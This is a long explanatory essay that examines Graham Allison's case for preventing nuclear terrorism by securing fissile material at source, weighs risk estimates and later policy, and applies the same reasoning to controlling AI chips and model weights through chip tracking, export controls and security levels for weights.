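# Nuclear terrorism as a preventable catastrophe, and the case for securing AI chips and model weights at source

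## Why did Graham Allison argue that nuclear terrorism could be prevented?

Nuclear terrorism, in its strict sense, is the detonation of a nuclear bomb by a non-state group. No group has ever done this. In 2004 Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who had worked on the former Soviet arsenal as a US assistant secretary of defense, published *Nuclear Terrorism*. He argued that such an attack was inevitable if governments carried on as they were, but that they could prevent it at an affordable price by keeping one scarce ingredient out of terrorists' hands.

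Allison's thesis covers only nuclear explosions. A "dirty bomb" scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosive and does not need scarce fissile material. In a November 2004 talk, transcribed in Allison and Myers (2004), *Nuclear Terrorism*, he called a dirty-bomb attack certain to come and mostly "not a big deal". He also said that no amount of security would stop every future terrorist attack, but he argued that the worst kind, a nuclear explosion, could be prevented.

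### The setting

The worry behind the book dates from 1991. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 22,000 tactical nuclear weapons (short-range ones for the battlefield) were spread across 14 of its 15 republics. Another 3,200 long-range ones were in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Allison (2018), an article also titled *Nuclear Terrorism*, recounts a television appearance that December by Dick Cheney, then the US secretary of defense. Cheney estimated that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their stockpile, as many as 250 weapons could go missing.

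A month earlier, after a failed coup in Moscow, Congress had passed an amendment by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that paid for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The Nunn–Lugar programme began with $400 million from the defence budget and grew to more than $1 billion a year across three departments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012). The weapons outside Russia were returned to Russia or scrapped, and nobody has found a loose one since. Securing the material used to make weapons took longer. In about 2002, Allison and Kokoshin's *The New Containment* cited US Department of Energy reports that two-thirds of the nuclear material in Russia still lacked adequate security.

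Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Hansell and Potter, talk of "loose nukes" mostly concerned sales to hostile states, and few experts believed that terrorists wanted to kill on a nuclear scale. After the attacks, the conventional wisdom was that some did. A month later, the CIA told President George W. Bush that an agent had reported a stolen Russian bomb in New York. The report was false, but Allison emphasised it in his Financial Times article *Ban Their Bomb* (2004) because the government had no good reason to dismiss it when it came in.

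### The bottleneck

The scarce ingredient in a nuclear bomb is fissile material, either highly enriched uranium (HEU) or separated plutonium, and nobody can make a bomb without it. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope U-235. Enrichment plants raise that share to at least 20% to make HEU, and to about 90% for weapons-grade uranium. Plutonium forms in nuclear reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant must then separate it from the spent fuel.

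Producing highly enriched uranium or plutonium is the hardest part of making a bomb. Bunn and Maslin (2010), in *All Stocks of Weapons-Usable Nuclear Materials Worldwide Must be Protected*, point out that it took more than 90% of the effort of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first bombs. They judge the task "almost certainly" beyond any terrorist group. Allison estimated that a state would need billions of dollars and about a decade of work in large plants that outsiders can see. He noted in 2004 that Iran had been trying for some eighteen years.

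The remaining steps are much easier. US government assessments repeatedly concluded that a sophisticated group could build a crude bomb if it got enough material, and American intelligence believed this was true of al-Qaeda in particular. Terrorists who want to destroy one city don't need the kind of warhead a state wants, which is safe, reliable and light enough for a missile. Allison (2009) notes in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* that the CIA estimated stolen or purchased material would have cut the time Saddam Hussein needed for a bomb from years to months.

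Allison's critics have a point that a nuclear attack would still be hard to carry out. Bunn and Maslin themselves say that making and delivering even a crude bomb would rank among the most complex operations any terrorist group has attempted, with many chances to fail. James Moore, an analyst at Canada's defence department, went further in a review of Allison's *Nuclear Terrorism*. He agrees that material is the main obstacle but argues that Allison understates how hard it is both to get the material and to turn it into a weapon. If Moore is right, an attack is less likely than Allison thought, but the way to prevent one is still to keep terrorists from getting the material.

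Nuclear material is much harder to stop once it has been stolen. The quantity a bomb needs is small, its radiation is faint, and it would travel among millions of legitimate shipments. Allison liked to repeat a quip by the arms control expert Albert Carnesale that anyone who doubts terrorists could get a bomb into New York should consider hiding it in a bale of marijuana. He also cited figures showing that seizures caught about 13% of the cocaine that passed through Mexico on its way to the United States. These difficulties explain the appeal of securing at source, which means preventing a catastrophe by guarding a scarce input where someone makes or stores it, before anyone can take it.

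### The argument

Put as premises and a conclusion, Allison's case goes like this:

1. Without fissile material there can be no nuclear explosion.
2. Terrorists cannot make fissile material. Only states can.
3. So terrorists can explode a nuclear bomb only if they get a weapon, or the material for one, from a state's stock.
4. The world's stock is large but finite, and governments know how to lock up things they do not want to lose.
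5. So if governments lock up all of it, terrorists cannot explode a nuclear bomb.

Allison summarized his argument as "No fissile material, no nuclear explosion, no nuclear terrorism." He thought nuclear terrorism, unlike bioterrorism, was a finite problem.

Few people dispute that a bomb needs fissile material or that terrorists cannot produce it, but the argument could fail on its premise that the material can be locked up securely. Allison defended that premise by comparing the material to the gold in Fort Knox and the treasures in the Kremlin Armory, which the United States and Russia do not lose. When a senator told him that guarding nuclear material as securely as gold was too ambitious, he answered that anyone who had called the existing standard good enough would look silly after the first explosion.

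That is a fair retort about priorities, but the analogy is weaker than he suggested. The gold at Fort Knox is kept in one place, in bars that a guard can count, while fissile material is spread across many sites, including research reactors on university campuses. Much of it is in bulk form, so measurement errors can hide a small theft. Bunn and Maslin report that in nearly all cases where police seized stolen HEU or plutonium, the owner had never noticed the loss. Cheney's 1991 calculation about warheads also applies to fissile material. Bunn estimated that the world held enough HEU and separated plutonium for about 200,000 weapons, so a guard force that kept 99.9% of it would still have lost enough for 200.

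None of this makes the conclusion false, but it shows how heavily the conclusion depends on the word "all." Allison knew the undertaking was huge, and held that governments lacked the will to do it. His *Nuclear Terrorism* article in Russia in Global Affairs calls the task "a challenge to international will and determination" and says that the technical means already exist.

### The three no's

Allison turned the argument into a programme for governments, the doctrine of the three no's: no loose nukes anywhere, no new nascent nukes (the ability to make fissile material in countries that did not yet have it), and no new nuclear weapons states.

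Loose nukes are nuclear weapons or fissile material guarded so poorly that someone could steal or sell them. To eliminate them, Allison wanted the United States and Russia to write a joint "gold standard" of security and bring their own stocks up to it as fast as was technically possible. Each would test the other's defences, so that each president could assure his citizens that no stolen bomb would reach them from the other country. The two would then take the standard to every other state with weapons or material. Where a site could not meet it, they would remove the material. The US government had already done this in Kazakhstan, where it bought about 1,000 pounds of highly enriched uranium from an unprotected site and shipped it to Tennessee.

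Allison's principle of "no new nascent nukes" meant that no country should gain a new national capacity to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. This rule is hard to apply because enrichment plants also make fuel for ordinary power reactors, so a government can build most of what it needs for a bomb while claiming to pursue an energy policy. Allison asked for intrusive inspections of suspect sites, a ban on producing fissile material, and some means of enforcing both. He treated Iran as the test case, and proposed offering it an American promise not to attack to change its regime, backed by a credible threat to destroy the plants before they started running.

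The last of the three would allow no nuclear powers beyond the existing ones. Allison counted eight in 2004: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan and Israel. The test was North Korea, which had taken 8,000 spent fuel rods out of international monitoring and was extracting plutonium from them. He later counted "eight and a half" powers, with North Korea as the half, for example in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Nuclear Terrorism* (MIT Technology Review, 2008).

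Iran and North Korea matter to nuclear terrorism because locking up the world's fissile material works only while there is a fixed amount of it, in known places, under owners who want to keep it. A new enrichment plant adds to both the stock and the number of sites to secure. A new nuclear state may guard its material poorly, and it may also sell it. Security doesn't help if the owner is willing to sell, and Allison thought North Korea would sell whatever it made to whoever could pay. An enrichment plant is also big and slow to build, so other governments can see it and bargain over it before it is finished, whereas they would probably never see a parcel of finished material change hands.

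The bans on new plants and new nuclear states keep the stock of weapons and material from growing faster than guards can secure it. They also require far more of other countries than securing existing stocks does. A government may well welcome money for better fences around its own uranium, but it has less reason to give up a technology that others keep. Allison conceded in YaleGlobal Online's *Time to Bury a Dangerous Legacy* (2008) that nobody could simply command or coerce these steps, and that a rule under which America and Russia need nuclear weapons but Iran must not have them is "difficult to sell to nuclear have-nots".

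### How can a thing be both inevitable and preventable?

Allison argued that a nuclear terrorist attack was inevitable if governments did no more than they were doing in 2004, and preventable if they carried out the programme. The most common objection to the book was that these claims contradict each other, because something preventable cannot be inevitable. They would contradict each other if they were unconditional, but each depends on what governments do.

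Allison admits that repeating this got him nowhere. He credits a better reply to the investor Warren Buffett, whose insurance business involved judging the risk of rare disasters, and who forbade his companies to insure against nuclear terrorism. The reply uses compound probability. Let *p* be the chance of an attack in any one year. The chance of getting through that year without one is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 10%, the chance of fifty years without an attack is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so an attack within that time is 99.5% likely. If governments cut *p* to 1%, the chance of fifty years without an attack rises to 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. An attack is eventually all but inevitable if the yearly risk stays the same, but policy can reduce that risk.

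This resolves the contradiction, but it does not show that the catastrophe is preventable in the sense the book's argument requires. At a risk of 1% a year, an attack within fifty years is still 39.5% likely, and few people would call that prevention. Governments would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.1% to bring the fifty-year figure below 5%. Allison's stronger claim, that his programme would reduce the danger to nearly zero, depends on the argument about fissile material.

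The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. Neither is obviously true. The risk changes as guards improve or new producers appear. The years are also linked, because whatever makes nuclear terrorism hard or easy affects all of them, and everyone is unsure how hard it is. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 20% a year or practically zero. The average is still 10%, but the likelihood of an attack within fifty years is now about 50% rather than 99.5%.

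The 10% figure is an illustration that Allison introduces with an "if", and nobody measured it. His actual forecast in 2004 was that an attack within ten years was more likely than not, and he took bets on it and lost. Spread evenly, a 51% chance over a decade comes to about 7% a year. He called the forecast his "best guess", since no method exists for predicting such an event. Other people's guesses varied widely. The physicist Richard Garwin told Congress in 2007 that the risk of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was perhaps 20% a year. A writer at the blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) thought it was ten times lower, and Gary Ackerman and William Potter were also more guarded than Allison in 2008. The formula correctly compounds Garwin's figure to 89% over ten years and the blogger's to 18%, but it can't be used to tell which estimate is right.

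Some writers on artificial intelligence now argue for guarding model weights and specialised chips at source, as Allison wanted governments to guard uranium and plutonium. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. The chips provide compute, the processing power developers need to train and run models.

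## How large was the risk, and did securing nuclear material reduce it?

The urgency of Allison's programme depends on how likely an attack was. Ackerman and Potter, in *Catastrophic nuclear terrorism* (2008), take a more guarded view of the danger than Allison does. In their analysis, an attack requires both demand, meaning a group's wish to explode a nuclear bomb, and supply, meaning its access to a weapon or the material for one.

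### The two groups that tried

Ackerman and Potter list several reasons terrorists could want a nuclear bomb: mass killing, terror, prestige, rivalry with other groups, revenge, and the belief that a corrupt world must perish before a better one can begin. Yet they found credible evidence of a serious attempt to get one by only two groups. Most terrorists stick to weapons that are easier to get, more reliable and good enough for their purposes.

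One of the two was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It was rich and had tens of thousands of followers in Russia, reportedly including scientists at the Kurchatov Institute, a Moscow research centre with a large and poorly guarded stock of HEU. Its leader met senior Russian politicians in 1992. One of his lieutenants' notebooks contained the question "Nuclear warhead. How much?" and several prices in the millions of dollars. The cult also bought a sheep farm in Australia, partly to mine uranium. It never obtained a nuclear weapon or fissile material, and turned to chemical weapons because they were easier.

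Al-Qaeda tried to buy HEU in 1993 and seems to have fallen for several frauds, including one involving "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. Osama bin Laden later met two Pakistani nuclear experts in Afghanistan and questioned them about making weapons. Ackerman and Potter found no credible evidence that al-Qaeda ever made much progress towards a weapon.

They attribute the failures partly to the groups themselves, which had too little technical knowledge, no experience of the nuclear black market, and too many projects at once. They also think some sites were more secure, and underpaid Russian scientists more loyal, than the buyers expected.

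These failures support Allison's claim that fissile material is the bottleneck, but they also suggest that his odds were too high. Aum tried to buy what it needed in Russia when security there was at its worst. Bunn (2009), in *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism*, recalls gaping holes in fences and sites with no detector to catch someone carrying plutonium out in a briefcase. Aum was wealthy and had excellent contacts, yet it still got nothing. That is only one case, and Ackerman and Potter do not rule out luck.

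### The sceptics' case

In his review of Allison, Moore asks why al-Qaeda did not build a bomb in the 1990s, when conditions looked ideal, and why it then gave up the advantage of surprise by attacking on 11 September 2001. Al-Qaeda may have misjudged how the United States would respond, but Moore thinks it may well have had no prospect of a bomb worth waiting for.

Moore also doubts that there was much nuclear material to buy. By the end of 2004, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, had confirmed 18 trafficking incidents involving highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium, totaling about 8.5 kg of HEU and less than 0.4 kg of plutonium. The simplest kind of bomb needs 40 to 50 kg of HEU, so known trafficking over more than a decade amounted to about a fifth of the HEU needed for one bomb. In 2009, Bunn still put the number of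 confirmed thefts and losses at about 18. The true figure may be higher, since states report to the agency voluntarily and owners have seldom noticed that anything was missing. Moore, following the Canadian analyst Robin Frost, replies that a lack of evidence for a large black market is not proof that clever smugglers run one.

Allison quoted the physicist David Albright as saying that whoever wrote "Superbomb", an al-Qaeda document, understood short cuts to a crude nuclear explosive. Moore points out that Albright also called parts of it "remarkably inaccurate or naive" and said that it left out many critical steps.

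The political scientist John Mueller offered a much lower estimate than anyone else. He listed about twenty hurdles that a plot would have to clear and supposed that the terrorists had a one in three chance at each, which gives an overall chance of less than one in three billion. That result depends almost entirely on the guess of one in three. If the chance at each hurdle is one in two, the overall chance is about one in a million, more than 3,000 times higher. The calculation also treats the hurdles as independent, but a group capable enough to steal uranium is probably better than average at smuggling it too, and a group that fails once can try again.

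Allison replied to the sceptics in *Nuclear Attack a Worst-Case Reality?* (The Washington Times, 2008). He cited al-Qaeda's stated wish for a bomb and other experts who shared his alarm. Matthew Bunn had used a mathematical model to estimate a 29% chance of an attack over ten years, and the average estimate in a 2005 poll of security experts for Senator Lugar was the same.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts had so little evidence to base their estimates on. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) critically examines Bunn's model, which gives a 30% chance each year that a group will try to buy material on the black market and a 20% chance that the attempt will succeed. Bunn estimated both numbers by considering Aum and al-Qaeda, which tried and failed, and he acknowledged this limitation. Ackerman and Potter quote a 2004 figure from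 Bunn of only 5%, though it may be for a different period or type of attack.

Downes and Hobbs conclude that nobody can attach a meaningful probability to nuclear terrorism. They report that published estimates differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, from Mueller's one in three billion to Allison's more than one in two a year. The top figure is a mistake, because Allison's odds covered a decade rather than a year. Replacing it with Richard Garwin's estimate of 20% a year hardly narrows the range.

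### Why Ackerman and Potter called the risk "endurable"

The damage is less disputed. Ackerman and Potter think the most likely attack is a single crude bomb of less than 20 kilotons, roughly the power of the Hiroshima bomb, exploded at ground level in a large city. It would flatten almost every unreinforced building within about a mile and a half. It would probably kill between 50,000 and 500,000 people and seriously injure about as many. One simulation they cite adds 200,000 later deaths from cancer. The direct cost, including the value of the lives lost, could exceed $1 trillion, compared with $83 billion for the attacks of 11 September.

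Ackerman and Potter nonetheless call the global risk "endurable". Their chapter appeared in a book that distinguished global catastrophes humanity would survive from those that would end it. Bombs in several financial capitals could cause a worldwide economic crisis, but they would not threaten the species. They keep the label even for their most extreme scenario, in which terrorists trick nuclear states into a full-scale war, which they consider extremely unlikely. Ackerman held much the same view fifteen years later. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) judge that a terrorist bomb in New York would be catastrophic but would not threaten humanity, except perhaps through remote knock-on effects.

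The risk of nuclear terrorism could grow even if it is endurable now. In 2008, Ackerman and Potter rated the chance of one or a few small nuclear explosions as "moderate" at the time and "moderate to high" within the next hundred years. They did not calculate these ratings, but their reasons are clear. More groups held beliefs that could justify killing on that scale, more states might acquire weapons, and technology might make the material easier to produce.

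The last of these matters most for Allison's argument, which assumes that only states can make fissile material. Laser enrichment could in theory work faster than existing plants, in a smaller building and with less electricity, so a rich and skilled group might manage it in secret. Such a group could make material for several bombs, and guarding government stores would not stop it. Ackerman and Potter add that lasers had proved much more complex and expensive than their developers expected. Allison's assumption still held when they wrote, but advances in technology could make it false.

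This is one reason they want governments to work on demand as well as supply. Another is that some material will remain within reach for as long as states keep nuclear weapons. Most of their urgent proposals still concern supply: using less HEU, setting binding security standards, and moving Russia's short-range weapons into central storage. On the demand side, they argue that few groups will have both the motive and the ability, so police and intelligence services should be able to identify them early. Over the longer term, they suggest teaching the public about radiation, because terrorists gain less from attacking people who fear it less.

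### What governments did, and what came undone

Governments removed a lot of material. Allison counts 52 states with weapons-usable material in 1991, 38 in 2009 and 24 in 2016, so as many states gave theirs up in the last seven years as in the previous eighteen. The faster pace coincided with the four Nuclear Security Summits, which President Barack Obama started and which drew leaders from more than 50 countries between 2010 and 2016. Allison credits the summits' deadlines, because leaders needed progress to announce at each meeting. After 2004, operators also closed more than 50 civilian research reactors that ran on HEU or converted them to fuel that cannot be used in a bomb.

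Ukraine shows why removing nuclear material mattered. In 2010 it held enough for 15 bombs, at sites that included Kharkov and Sevastopol. By 2012 it had given all of it up. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea, which includes Sevastopol, and armed groups took over government buildings in eastern Ukraine.

Counting states overstates the progress, however, because the largest stocks stayed where they were. The United States and Russia hold about 90% of the world's nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan were both making more fissile material when Allison wrote in 2018, and a 2016 index by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, placed both among the four countries with the least secure nuclear material, along with Iran and North Korea. Still, a bomb needs only tens of kilograms, so removing the material from a badly guarded university reactor can reduce the risk more than its small share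 of the world's stock suggests.

By 2009, according to Bunn, American money and advice had fixed the worst weaknesses at Russian sites, although corruption among the guards remained a danger. This cooperation broke down after Russia seized Crimea. The Obama administration imposed sanctions and cancelled joint programmes, and the two countries stopped sharing methods for protecting weapons and material. Some wider agreements against smuggling survived, but in 2018 Allison was still calling for the main work to resume. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made that harder.

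Iran is the most serious gap in 2026. Allison counted the 2015 nuclear agreement among the successes because it shrank Iran's stock of enriched uranium by 98% and let inspectors monitor the rest. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran resumed enriching uranium to higher levels. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and they attacked the country again in February 2026.

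The bombing destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's capacity to make HEU, but left outsiders unable to locate the existing HEU. The IAEA's last estimate, 440.9 kg, dates from 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish the stock's current size, composition or location. For comparison, the Hiroshima bomb used about 60 kg of more highly enriched uranium.

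The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said he believes Iran's enriched uranium is still at its nuclear sites, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026), but his inspectors cannot check. A month earlier, the agency said in a confidential report that it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). In November Iran was still keeping inspectors out of every site bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing started, but the agency did not know its exact location or whether it held any nuclear material.

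If some of the uranium went missing, other countries might not find out. But none of this means that terrorists have it or are about to get it, and a government that hides material from inspectors may still guard it very well against thieves.

### Testing Allison's forecast

Allison bet $51 against $49 that terrorists would explode a nuclear bomb by the end of 2014, and he lost. In 2018 he gave the same odds for the decade to the end of 2024, and no attack came then either.

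Two decades without a nuclear terrorist attack should change an estimate of the risk more if that estimate made them unlikely. If the chance of an attack in each decade is *q*, the chance of two decades without one is (1 − *q*)².

| Chance of an attack per decade | Chance of two quiet decades |
|---|---|
| 51% (Allison's odds) | 0.24 |
| 29% (Bunn's model) | 0.50 |
| 5% (illustration) | 0.90 |
| 1% (illustration) | 0.98 |

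Two decades without a nuclear terrorist attack are about 3.8 times as likely if the risk per decade is 5% as if it is 51%. Someone who initially thought those two figures equally likely should now put about 79% on the lower one. The same record favors 5% over Bunn's 29% by only about 1.8 to 1, and it barely helps distinguish 5% from 1%.

Allison defended his estimate by comparing it to a coin weighted to land heads 51% of the time. One tails, or one quiet decade, is very weak evidence against that weighting, and two in a row will happen about a quarter of the time. He concluded that it would take a lifetime of quiet decades to prove him wrong. That is roughly right if proof means overwhelming odds, since it would take five quiet decades to favour a 5% risk per decade over a 51% risk by more than 20 to 1. But inconclusive evidence still counts, and so far all of it favours a risk below 51%.

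Allison's 2004 forecast was conditional on governments taking no significant new action, or staying "on autopilot", as he put it in The Washington Times. They did act, so the attack-free decade that followed is a poor test of the forecast, even though it settled his bets. His second forecast had no such condition. He weighed what governments had done against what had got worse and still put the probability at 51%, with three years of the decade already over. That forecast's failure counts fully against him, but one decade without an attack favours an estimate of 5% over one of 51% by only 1.9 to 1.

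The absence of an attack also does not show whether prevention worked. Suppose the risk was always 5% a decade, or that it would have been 51% if governments had not cut it to 5%. In both cases, the chance of two decades without an attack is 90%, so the absence of one does not favour either explanation.

Other evidence is mixed on whether the risk was always low or fell because nuclear material was secured. Aum Shinrikyo's failure to obtain a nuclear weapon in Russia in the early 1990s suggests that the risk was well below Allison's estimate even before most of the security work. The removal of uranium from Ukraine suggests that the work eliminated real opportunities for theft. The most plausible reading is that Allison overestimated the danger and that his programme still reduced it, but nobody can say by how much.

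Allison's fallback is that the exact figure hardly matters, because the consequences are so terrible and the precautions so cheap that governments should take them whether the odds are 51% or 15%. Even at 5% a decade, Ackerman and Potter's casualty range implies an average of 2,500 to 25,000 deaths per decade, which would justify many fences and reactor conversions, but not every policy. If governments ignore the probability, a large enough catastrophe can justify almost anything. Moore's chief complaint is that an exaggerated threat encourages extreme responses, such as preventive war and warrantless wiretapping, and draws attention away from the dull work of securing material.

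### Several imperfect defences

Allison's argument depends on governments locking up all the material, and Iran shows how far they are from doing that. Michael Levi offered a less demanding standard in *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007). He argued that several imperfect layers of defence can together defeat a plot, because the terrorists have to get past every one.

In Ackerman and Potter's account, a plot has four steps: get the material, build the bomb, move it to the target and set it off. If defenders have an even chance of stopping the plot at each step, it succeeds about 6% of the time. If better guards raise the chance of stopping it at the first step to 90%, the plot's chance of success falls to just over 1%. Guarding material is therefore very valuable even when it is imperfect.

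An equal improvement at any other step would help just as much, so the arithmetic alone is no reason to concentrate on the source. Bunn agrees that a defence needs several layers, but he thinks preventing theft offers the most leverage because stolen material is so hard to find again.

Levi's layers have the same weakness as Mueller's hurdles, in that one advantage can get a plot past several of them. Ackerman and Potter think state support could change the odds more than any other single factor. A group that received a working weapon from a state would not have to steal material or build anything. Bunn considers it highly unlikely that a state would hand one over, since investigators might trace the bomb and the retaliation would destroy the regime. Allison is less confident that the threat of retaliation works. North Korea helped Syria build a reactor for making plutonium, which Israel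 bombed in 2007, yet the United States took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism the following year.

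## How is the argument applied to AI chips and model weights?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the fullest case for applying nuclear methods to AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. They want to stop terrorists and other "rogue actors" from using AI to make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

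"Superintelligence Strategy" treats rival superpowers as a separate problem. It argues that they already deter one another, because each could sabotage an AI project that threatened to give another lasting dominance. Terrorists are less predictable and so harder to deter, so governments have to limit terrorists' access to AI chips and model weights.

The paper proposes three ways to do this. Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping smugglers from moving them. Information security means guarding model weights and the research ideas behind them. AI security covers the models that companies let the public use. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and check the identity of customers, such as virologists, who have a good reason to ask about pathogens.

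Compute security and information security are forms of securing at source. AI security is also needed because a terrorist can use a model through an ordinary account without stealing it. Allison's programme has no equivalent, because no government gives customers supervised access to its nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect each of these defences to fail sometimes, so they rely on several. This approach is closer to Levi's layered defence than to Allison's demand that governments lock up everything.

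### Why chips resemble fissile material

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, unlike data and algorithms. Few companies can make the best ones, and making them is intricate and expensive, like enriching uranium. Most AI chips are in large data centres, which are hard to hide.

The comparison also requires chips to matter as much to AI as uranium does to a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its score on standard tests. This is good evidence that a group without many chips could not train a leading model, but weaker evidence that it could not use one whose weights it already had, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

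Under the proposed controls, anyone selling advanced chips would need a licence and would have to tell the government which chips they were selling, who was buying them and whether the buyer planned to pass them on. Buyers with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would compare these records with the chips they found in data centres, helped by tamper-evident cameras like those nuclear inspectors use. Satellite pictures would help them find undeclared data centres. Owners would also have to prove that they had destroyed worn-out chips, so that nobody could secretly resell them.

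Unlike uranium, chips can report where they are. A trusted computer at a known place sends a chip a query and times the reply. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away, because even light can only make a 1,200 km round trip in that time. A chip can seem further away than it is by answering late, but it cannot seem nearer. Queries from several places narrow the position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to tell which country the chip is in.

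A chip could also stop working unless its digital permit is renewed periodically, or refuse to connect to chips outside an approved list. That would make it harder to assemble the large clusters that training requires. Hendrycks and colleagues say these features would reduce the number of working chips that smugglers deliver, but not to zero.

### Would China cooperate?

The paper takes the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States paid to secure Soviet weapons, as a model for cooperation between rivals. America helped Russia guard its uranium out of self-interest, since a theft would have endangered both countries. The paper argues that if America began treating its own chips like fissile material, this might encourage China to do the same.

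This is reasonable as far as terrorists are concerned, but American chip controls are aimed mainly at China. The United States wanted Russia to keep its uranium safe, whereas it wants to stop China from getting the best chips at all. China could easily see a worldwide register of chips as a tool for keeping it behind. The timing is different too, because Nunn–Lugar began as the Soviet Union was collapsing and Russia needed the money.

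In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, repeats his call for America to coordinate with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". The two aims are compatible, but each makes the other harder to negotiate.

### The record of chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and legal sales have fallen. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that China's share of revenue at Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was down to 9% in the company's 2026 financial year. The controls still allow some sales, and the government has not always checked buyers carefully. Mills describes an approved sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared to be empty and whose owners had links to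 a fund on the US trade blacklist.

Smugglers have also found ways around the rules. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions involving relabelled goods, stops in Southeast Asia and companies that looked legitimate. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) values the chips in four such cases at hundreds of millions of dollars and notes that the enforcement agency has little money by comparison.

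Other chips seem to have passed to new users after an ordinary purchase. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026) reports that chips reached universities that the US government had blacklisted.

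Critics increasingly ask what Nvidia knew about the smuggling of its chips. In October, US officials reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). In November, 15 security and AI policy specialists, including a former CIA inspector general, wrote to the attorney general asking whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after seeing evidence that those customers were diverting chips (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026).

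EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) notes that the number of chips that have reached China this way was still unknown after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress. Even so, the known cases are far larger than the confirmed trafficking in nuclear material, which did not total enough for one bomb. Companies ship chips in bulk as ordinary commercial goods, so smugglers have far more to divert and far more legitimate trade to hide in.

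The cases concern buyers in China, who have more money and better contacts than most terrorist groups. Still, the cases show that a government can license chips without knowing where they end up.

Congress is considering a remedy, the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to verify where their advanced chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options in the draft are inspections, statements by the companies themselves, and signals from the chips. These differ greatly in strength, since a company diverting chips can also sign a false statement.

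The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

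The version that a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and describes the inspections only as "periodic". In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman, who says she has no legal training, rightly objects that if a data centre's owners know when inspectors are coming, they can move the evidence first (Rehman, 2026). Nuclear inspectors sometimes arrive at short notice for this reason. In late November negotiators were still deciding whether the bill would go into the annual defence act.

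Better tracking of American chips would not cover the chips China makes itself. Mills reports that Chinese makers had 41% of the country's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from about 95% in 2022. Mills suggests that the controls sped up this shift. They probably did, although Beijing had been subsidising its chip industry for years before they began. These market shares don't show how much compute China has in total, because they don't account for how powerful the servers are.

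A second large chip producer need not make it much easier for terrorists to get chips, as long as it guards what it makes. But an American register cannot cover chips that Chinese companies make and sell, so a complete inventory will depend more on the Chinese government as those companies' share grows.

### Guarding the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, sets out the five security levels usually used to judge how well model weights are protected. It defines each level by the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop.

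| Security level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

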